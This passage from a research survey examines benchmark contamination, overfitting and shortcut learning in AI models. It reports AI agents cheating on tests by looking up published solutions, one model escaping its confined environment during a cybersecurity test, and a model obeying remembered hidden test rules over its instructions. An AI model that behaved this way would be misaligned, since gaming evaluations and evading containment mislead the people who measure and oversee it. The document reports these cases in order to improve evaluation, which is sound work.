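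This is classical leakage, and the evidence of exposure is much stronger than any estimate of how much it raised the scores. Baidu offers the model as a starting point for other people's research, so a team that fine-tunes ERNIE and reports its HumanEval score will inherit the leak, perhaps without knowing.

### Rules from a test the model could not see

Leaks can also enter during post-training. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page describes each task in that benchmark, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, as a folder with an instruction, a computing environment and a test script. The script grades the work by rules hidden from the agent. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nevertheless stated such rules as if they were part of its instructions. Qin and colleagues report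 that it did so in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so post-training is the likeliest source.

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0. During normal work, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and K3 did so on one. When the team instead asked each model to list its instructions and supplied the opening of its reasoning, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) and K3 on 6 of 66. These rates are not directly comparable to the original one, which is a share of attempts rather than tasks. The replication is also small, and 9 out of 63 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 25%.

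An automatic judge counted the cases, and some of the "hidden rules" may be good guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Textbooks give conventional ranges for choral voices, so a model trained on them could come close without having seen the test. A task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain as a guess. K3.1 Pro's reasoning included a physical reason for making an extra correction, but then rejected the correction on the grounds that the instructions forbade it. The instructions did not forbid it, yet the hidden test accepted the uncorrected value.

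The best evidence of recall is that K3.1 Pro kept applying a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task file to contradict it. This is worse than an inflated score, because an agent that follows a remembered test over its instructions doesn't do the task it was given.

As on SWE-bench Verified, remembered details help most when a test depends on them. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) audited the coding benchmark SWE-Milestone and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones had a test that relied on a name or file path the agent could neither read nor infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units. But removing the affected tests left the leaderboard's ranking largely unchanged. Unstated requirements can therefore lower every agent's score substantially without changing the ranking much, at least when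 no agent remembers unusually many of the missing details.

### How much exposure raises a score

To measure how much a leaked test set raises scores, researchers have to leak one deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Rylan Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

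The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics. That is surely right for these models, but even those not exposed to the solutions solved almost nothing, so the models had little skill to build on. A capable model might learn a method from a leaked solution and apply it to the reworded problem.

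Exposure left a trace well before it raised scores. The team measured loss, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the reference solutions, and fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of copies, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For clean data, E was 3.594. With even one copy in the training data, almost every model achieved a lower loss than that. If the curve holds, no amount of clean training could match one leaked copy on this measure, although one copy did nothing for the number of problems solved. A detector that relies on low loss can therefore be right about exposure and still say nothing about whether the score is inflated.

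Scores also depended on temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random as it is raised. Going from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can derail a recitation. Evaluators could easily check for such a steep drop as a warning sign of contamination.

None of these copy counts applies directly to a model like ERNIE, which has about 800 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, which suggests fewer would be enough. But extra fresh text diluted the effect, and ERNIE was pretrained on about 120 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the main experiment.

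*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect on two existing models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Singh wrote 2,048 new task families, each with a code-like key and four possible answers. Only a private list linked the keys to the right answers, so a model without the list could do no better than chance (25%). For each model and type of task, Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. For every task, each model therefore had one version trained on the answer and one that was not.

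König and colleagues want this kind of comparison between models with and without exposure, but consider it too expensive for pretraining frontier models. Exposure raised scores by between 3.22 points (Mistral on database queries) and 10.66 points (Gemma on the same queries), and all four effects were statistically significant.

The size of the gains is hard to interpret. They look small, at 3 to 11 points, given that each adapter was trained 64 times on each of its answers, but Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength and sampled at fairly high temperatures. Both settings affect the result. The tasks are also an extreme case, because skill doesn't help with them. *LeakScale* is best read as proof that exposure raises scores, not as an estimate of how many points to subtract for it.

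Unlike in the MATH experiment, the gains were still 3.21 to 10.31 points after rewording. The difference may depend on whether rewording removes the cue for the memorised answer. The small models had memorised long solutions that followed particular wording, whereas Singh's models had learned to connect a key with a value, and the rewording kept the key. Rewording a benchmark may therefore remove less contamination than evaluators expect.

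### Detection after reinforcement learning

Most detectors compare a model's behaviour on questions it may have seen with its behaviour on similar questions it has not. A typical sign of exposure is unusual confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such methods on models they had contaminated themselves. They fine-tuned the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. At first, several simple detectors distinguished the two halves with an AUC of about 0.73, and a method that assumes knowledge of the training distribution reached 0.89.

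The team then applied a short course of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and learns from the attempts that earn a higher reward. Detection of seen questions got worse in almost every case, even when this training used only clean questions, and it kept getting worse with more steps. The model had become more confident in general, so its confidence on seen and unseen questions converged. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a rule in the training objective, shared by many reinforcement-learning methods, that limits how far each update can move the model.

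Contamination raised scores by an average of 8.8 points before the reinforcement learning and still by about 5 points after it. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned reasoning models on benchmark questions as the last step of training. Most contamination detectors then did little better than chance, because the models also became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind.

These detectors did not include the continuation check that revealed contamination in ERNIE. That check requires the base model, so outsiders have only the weaker methods when a developer releases just the post-trained version or no weights at all. Finding no contamination in a reasoning model is therefore poor evidence that it was not trained on the test.

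If detection is unreliable, prevention matters more. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that constantly refreshed tests, an alternative to private ones, make it difficult to compare models over time. They propose publishing each question as numbers instead of text. When a language model processes a question, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to generate its answer. A benchmark could release these stored results, so that a model could answer the question but a developer would have no text to train on. Each model's internal numbers are different, so the scheme would also need a reliable way to convert one model's stored results into another's. A more basic worry is that if a model can answer a question from its stored results, a user can presumably get it to write the question out.

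### Answers found during the test

None of these precautions helps if an agent finds the answer while taking the test. In BrowseComp, agents search the web for obscure facts, so testers cannot cut off their web access. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved search of the logs found "unintended solutions" that the first search had missed. There were 3 more in single-agent runs and 11 in multi-agent runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives corresponding counts of 9 and 11.

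The corrections lowered scores slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73% for Opus as a single agent and from 74.72% to 74.01% for Sonnet. Sonnet's drop of 0.71 points came from nine questions, which implies a test of roughly 1,270 questions, so the newly found cases made up between 0.2% and 0.9% of each run. This range excludes cases the first search had already caught, so the full rate of finding answers was higher.

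Anthropic corrected the scores in two ways. For the single agents, it marked the flagged answers wrong, as the Anti-Hack score does. For the teams of agents, it blocked the leaks and ran the questions again, and Opus still got 8 of its 11 right. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered its score almost four times as much as blocking the leaks did. A rerun is the better method where it is practical, because it estimates what the agent can do without the leak.

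Anthropic linked its correction to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that recognises a public benchmark can look for the benchmark's answers instead of researching the question. This is a different form of leakage, because the answer reaches the model during the test rather than through its training data.

The problem can be much larger on other tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Earlier audits of such tests had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. In August 2026, Chivers reported in Semafor that Kimi K3 had escaped its confined environment during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely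 available online.

Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. Kouremetis's measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and the instructions made four cheat more often. Evaluators therefore need to restrict what an agent can access during a test and read the logs of its successes, even when the instructions are explicit.

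## Benchmark overfitting on ImageNet, school arithmetic and leaderboards

A developer can overfit a benchmark without training on any of its questions, by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. Every choice that depends on a score carries a little information about the test into the model. Researchers call the result adaptive overfitting, because developers adapt each new version to earlier scores. Restricting an agent's access and reading its logs do not prevent this.

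### How choosing by score overfits a test

If engineers fix k models in advance and score them all on n examples, then with at least 95% probability every score lies within

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

of that model's true accuracy. The error is of order √(log k / n), and the logarithm makes it grow slowly. With 10,000 examples, the margin is still only 3.0 points for a million models.

This bound no longer holds once engineers use earlier scores to design a model. Suppose half of the spam-filter company's 10,000 held-out emails are spam, and an engineer writes 1,000 filters that guess at random. The best of them scores about 51.6% by luck. The engineer then reverses every filter that scored below 50%, so that all 1,000 do slightly better than chance on these emails, and combines them by majority vote. The combined filter scores about 60% on the held-out emails, but it would still be right only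 half the time on future mail.

Only the combined filter depended on the scores, but the engineer could have ended up with any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such filters, one for each pattern of reversals. Replacing k with that number gives a margin of about 19 points. Since the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, the worst-case error after adaptive choice is of order √(k/n).

Nobody builds models this way on purpose, but ordinary research might do similar damage. The obvious place to check was a pair of image benchmarks that researchers had reused for about a decade.

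### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Paid workers then selected the photographs that showed a given class from grids of 48. The team tested a wide range of published models on 10,000 new photographs and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

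Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and the new scores lay close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Because both slopes are above 1, improvements on the old test came with larger improvements on the new one. A CIFAR-10 model that scored 90% on the old pictures would score about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 95% would score about 88%. Overfitting should have made the latest models lose the most accuracy, since they resulted from the most tuning, but they lost the least.

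Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the accuracy a model gained from tuning on the old images. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images. The sampling error is due to chance and is about one point at most with 10,000 images. Since the slopes are evidence against a growing adaptivity gap, the team's leading explanation was that the new images were slightly harder, which would make the drop a case of dataset shift, one of the five failures.

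They also showed that small changes in procedure could have an effect of this size. They assembled another ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, using the images that workers had selected most often. Average accuracy on this set was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, compared with 11.8 points lower on the main new set, although the team had checked the labels in both new sets. But selection frequency does not fully explain the drop on the main new set. Workers selected its photographs about as often (73% of the time) as the original ones (71%), so the new photographs must have been harder for the models in some way that this measure does not capture.

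A simple model reproduces the stable ranking. Suppose that each classifier has a single skill level s, and that the difficulty of a test's images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then, on certain assumptions,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every score, but the classifier with more skill still comes out ahead. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, though others have since used the line between old and new scores as the baseline for effective robustness. The formula also suggests when a ranking should break down, namely when some models have an advantage on one test that is not part of their general skill.

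### Why a decade of reuse did so little harm

The slopes can't show whether tuning inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, because the line would look the same either way. Ruling out such inflation would require new test data from the same draw as the old, and Recht and colleagues suggested looking for such data on competition platforms such as Kaggle.

During a Kaggle contest, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on their scores on another part, which are hidden during the contest. When both parts come from the same pool, harder examples in the hidden part cannot explain a gap between the two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little overfitting.

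Recht and colleagues had proposed two possible reasons for this resilience. One draws on the Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that reports a new score to a contestant only if it clearly beats the previous best. Researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to, since they mostly build on methods that set a clear record. If each record must improve the score by at least half a point, there can be at most 40 records between 80% and 100%, no matter how many versions fail, so researchers learn far less about the test set. The other possible reason is that researchers tried only a narrow range of models, all trained in similar ways on the same training set, and so tried few of the models that could have overfit the test set.

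The second reason applies less well to language models, because their developers choose the training data as well as the model, and can choose data with a particular benchmark in mind.

### New school arithmetic problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) repeated the rebuilding experiment on language models using GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and called the new set GSM1k. Other annotators solved every problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed.

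The new problems were carefully matched to the old ones in difficulty. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets, although models that old solve few problems of either kind. The new problems were therefore probably no harder, so greater difficulty, the best explanation for the ImageNet results, probably doesn't apply here.

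Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drops appeared at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families, whereas the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. For a single model that solves about 80% of each set, chance could produce a gap of about 3 points, so consistent drops within a family are better evidence than most of the individual results. A model with a large drop could still have real skill. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

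To test whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned more tended to have larger drops, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. (The paper's abstract labels this figure r², which would imply a stronger link, but the analysis gives it as the correlation.) One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the test fairly low probability. Its developers had used a reward model trained on synthetic data, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on the right lines of reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

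Contamination was therefore probably only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. Choosing a version this way is adaptive overfitting in the classical sense, but the study could not measure how much it contributed.

The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because a capable model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

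All these results date from mid-2024, when the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K. Scores that high leave little room to measure differences in later models, so researchers now test for overfitting on harder problems.

### Altered coding tasks

DeepSWE is a 2026 benchmark for coding agents. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks come from 91 open-source projects, but its makers wrote each task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. An agent's training data should therefore not contain the solutions, whereas it does contain those for SWE-bench. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames.

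In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues ran two agents on the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with "benchmaxxing", their word for optimising a model towards a benchmark without training on its test questions.

The altered tasks may simply be harder, since a new requirement gives an agent another way to fail. Qin and colleagues report no difficulty checks like those for GSM1k. An agent that met each added requirement 82% of the time, independently of everything else, would show a drop of about this size. Both agents lost nearly the same proportion of their original score (18% and 19%), which a general increase in difficulty would also produce. If overfitting were the main cause, one might expect Kimi-K3.1-Pro to lose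 clearly more than DeepSeek, because Kimi is the model that repeated hidden rules from another benchmark. But its drop was only 2.5 points larger, or about two tasks out of 89.

This does not rule out overfitting in either model, since both might have overfitted to a similar degree. A useful control would be to run both versions on agents whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared. If those agents also scored 13 to 16 points lower on the altered version, the alterations would account for the whole effect. Experienced programmers could also attempt both versions under timed conditions. Until someone runs one of these tests, MaxxBench is good evidence that scores on familiar tasks overstate how well agents do on slightly different ones, but it does little to establish why.

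### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for the type of question a benchmark uses. MMLU, for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a developer might add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this practice training on the test task. They do not consider it misconduct, and it does not involve leaked test questions.

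*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) compared older and newer base models on MMLU and GSM8K. The newer models scored higher than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computing power, but this advantage largely disappeared once every model was fine-tuned on the same task-specific data. Much of the apparent progress had come from better preparation for these kinds of test. König and colleagues' objection to such fine-tuning applies here too, because scores after fine-tuning partly reflect how readily a model adapts.

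Whether training on the test task counts as overfitting depends on what people take the score to mean. A school that wants a program to solve word problems has no reason to mind that its developer trained it on word problems. But the GSM8K score is misleading as a measure of general reasoning, because practice has raised the score by more than it raised that ability. Developers can overfit in this way with only a description of the benchmark, without the repeated scoring that gradually leaks information about the test.

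### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to prepare for. Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. Companies could still overfit to it by selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could privately test many versions of a model, publish the best one and withdraw the others. Only a handful of companies knew this was possible. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual scale, a 50-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 57% of the time.

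The site's operators disputed the paper, calling the simulation flawed and arguing that one company's choice to submit more models than another does not make the treatment unfair. Their argument has some force because versions can differ in quality, so a company that tests 20 and keeps the best may end up with a better model as well as a score inflated by luck.

The two effects are separable in principle. Let r be the share of the variation between versions that reflects real differences, with the rest due to chance in the votes. If both are roughly normally distributed, then

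real gain ≈ 50r and luck ≈ 50(1 − r)

If the 20 versions are nearly identical, r is close to 0 and almost all of the 50 points would disappear in a new round of voting, but if they are quite different and each has thousands of votes, r is close to 1 and most of the gain is real. The operators could remove most of the luck by scoring a published model only on votes cast after its release. Companies that know about private testing would still have an advantage over those that do not. The change also would not help if the real gain came only from pleasing the kind of people who vote on the site.

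### Do rankings outlast scores?

Hardt, profiled in October in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks still produced reliable rankings, though not reliable accuracy figures.

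His best evidence is ImageNot, a dataset his group made as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping the same size and number of classes. People curated ImageNet carefully, whereas the group chose ImageNot's images from a noisy web crawl using only the text of their captions. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that popular architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and that each improved on its predecessors by the same relative amount.

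But the group trained every architecture from scratch on ImageNot, so all of them had the same preparation. Nobody can do that with finished language models, whose developers chose different data and mostly keep it secret. These models may therefore differ in test preparation as well as in skill, as Hardt accepts in his essay.

Rankings of language models do change. When Qin and colleagues gave no credit for leaked answers, the top-ranked of four base models fell to last, although this was a worst-case calculation. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. The company, which makes a coding agent, replaced its benchmark with one whose solutions change 67% more files on average, and published six models' scores on both versions. Five models kept their order relative to one another, but SWE-2 fell from third to last as its score dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%. Its name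 suggests that it succeeds Cognition's own SWE-1.5, and a company could easily tune its own model to its own benchmark, even unintentionally. An equally possible explanation is that SWE-2 copes badly with larger tasks.

The other five models resemble the image classifiers. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, lost 9.1 points and the weakest of the five, Muse Wonder 1.0, lost 22.7, so Claude's lead over Muse grew from 7.6 points on the old version to 21.2 on the new one. Higher scores on the old version evidently reflected some ability that mattered even more on harder problems.

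Stricter marking can reorder a leaderboard even when the questions stay the same. *SWE-ABS* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used a language model to write plausible but wrong repairs for SWE-bench Verified tasks, then tests that catch them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and the new tests rejected about a fifth of the 11,041 patches checked. The top five agents lost an average of 14.56 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank.

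That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The top five moved by an average of 2.4 places, and when many agents have nearly equal scores, a small change can move all of them. Chance alone will also reorder them, and most benchmark papers don't give readers a way to tell whether it has. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16% of 445 language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Hardt's claim. Large gaps between models tend to persist on a new test, provided that the models had similar preparation, but the order of models with close scores often changes.

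### Private tests and safety thresholds

Benchmark overfitting takes a different form in foundation models. The classical studies found that reusing a test set did little damage, and no study of language models has isolated the effect of reuse. Similar harm now comes mainly from training on the test task, and probably also from publishing only the version that scored highest, partly by luck, out of many. The size of this harm is uncertain. The best-controlled experiment found that scores dropped by up to 8 points in some model families and hardly at all in the leading models of 2024. Scores fell further on altered coding tasks, but those comparisons did not control for difficulty.

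Keeping a benchmark private, the usual remedy for leaked questions, may help less than people hope. A study of benchmark saturation at ICML 2026 found that leading models approach the maximum score on private benchmarks as quickly as on public ones. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, scores on private benchmarks should rise more slowly. The finding is easier to explain if models really are improving, or if developers train on the type of task, which secrecy does not prevent. But private tests may differ from public ones in difficulty, so the comparison does not prove that secrecy is useless. Private tests also can't always be kept fully private. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers and trust the companies not to train on them. They kept back a few further problems in case the companies did.

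A test that researchers use once and then replace avoids repeated selection. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate one every six months from new scientific papers by asking models, for instance, to put shuffled sentences back in order. They publish the questions after each round so that others can check the results. To estimate how far a public benchmark overstates a model's ability, they divide the difference between its public score P and its private score C by the average of the two:

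2(P − C) / (P + C)

A model that scores 90% on public questions and 45% on private ones gets 0.67. But putting sentences in order is a different task from, say, solving mathematics problems, and a model could be worse at it without having overfitted to the public questions. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much any one of them has overfitted. Benchmarks that keep adding examples that current models fail have limits too. Hardt's group proved that progress on them can stall after a few rounds.

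Changes in score matter for safety even when models keep their rank, because thresholds for extra safeguards depend on scores. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on one set of photographs and 72.2% on another that a team had carefully built to match it, with no sign of cheating. A difference that large could decide whether the safeguards apply.

A developer can guard against adaptive overfitting by splitting a new test's tasks at random before anyone uses them, as Kaggle does. It would use one half during development and the other only once, to score the version it intends to release. Because the split is random, neither half should be systematically harder. With 500 tasks in each half and scores near 80%, a development score more than about 5 points above the final score would be evidence of overfitting. The developer could report both scores, and the number of versions it tried, in the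 audit trail Ganhotra proposes for leaderboards.

Randomly splitting a benchmark in half cannot reveal training on the test task, because such training raises the score on both halves equally. Detecting it requires tasks that test the same skill in a different form. It also requires checking, as was done for GSM1k, that the new tasks are no harder than the old ones.

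## Medical models that recognise the hospital

Randomly splitting a dataset cannot reveal a spurious correlation either. In medical imaging, the misleading feature is often the hospital that produced the image. Ten years after the KDD Cup's mammograms revealed which group a patient belonged to, a study of chest X-rays tested how much neural networks rely on such clues.

### Pneumonia at three institutions

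Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional neural networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, to detect pneumonia, and tested them on X-rays not used in training. The table gives each network's AUC (0.5 is chance).

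| Training hospitals | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at only one of the two large hospitals did worse at the other. Their results in Indiana were not significantly worse than at the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

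The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients in that set and 0.733 on the NIH patients. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai's rate was high because most of its patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and because the software that labeled their X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

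Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of X-rays from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

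Training at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### Why naming the hospital helps

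To check that the networks were using the difference in pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues varied it. They assembled several datasets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, always with 1,000 cases of pneumonia in total, and changed only how many of those cases came from each hospital. In one of the two most extreme versions, nearly all came from Mount Sinai:

| Hospital | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Rate |
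|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 990 | 9,010 | 9.9% |
| NIH | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

Suppose a model knows only the hospital and rates every Mount Sinai patient as high-risk. It flags 99.0% of the patients with pneumonia but only 47.4% of those without it (9,010 of 19,000). For a rule that sorts patients into two groups,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of sick patients flagged − share of healthy patients flagged)

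which gives 0.758 here. If each hospital had 500 cases, both shares would be 50% and the AUC would be 0.5, so knowing the hospital would be worthless.

The trained networks behaved as this arithmetic predicts. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With the rates in the table, it rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at NIH instead, it was 0.849 at the two hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana. The rise is firm evidence that the networks used the hospital to make their predictions. The fall in Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

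The shortcut is of little use to a doctor even at the hospitals that supplied the training data, because the doctor has to decide which patients within one hospital are ill. The network trained on both hospitals was barely better at Mount Sinai than the network trained only on Mount Sinai data (0.805 against 0.802), and it was slightly worse at NIH than the network trained only on NIH data.

### COVID-19 detectors

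Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a model could get a perfect score just by recognising the source.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images had a similar drop when tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

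The drop might have occurred because the Spanish patients had fainter signs of disease, rather than because the networks relied on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. They also swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

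They also warn that a good result at a new hospital does not prove that a model is sound, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. For example, their networks used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets.

### Pretraining without labels

All of these networks learned from images labeled with a diagnosis. Many medical foundation models instead pretrain on images without diagnoses, so at that stage they cannot learn a link between hospital and disease. The pretrained model turns each image into features, a list of numbers that describes the image, and a hospital can then train a small classifier on the features of a few hundred labeled cases. But if the features include the hospital's signature, the classifier can still learn the shortcut.

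Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found this problem in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its features, using negative X-rays from NIH and a mixture of positive and negative ones from an online collection. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall and got every NIH image right, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images from the online collection (40%) as COVID-19. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

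The team then traced the similarity of two images' features back to regions of the images. PubMedCLIP produced similar features for pairs of COVID-19 X-rays partly because both images had writing on them. The original CLIP, trained on everyday pictures, had the same weakness. When the team used its features to classify types of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% after they added a logo to every photograph, and recovered to 85.0% after they removed the features most responsive to text. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such shortcuts more to the training objective than to the data. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and writing in an image often helps it do so.

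Methods that use no captions can preserve a hospital's signature too. One of them, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the model to pick out the matching copy from a batch. For one copy with features z, the model minimises

L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

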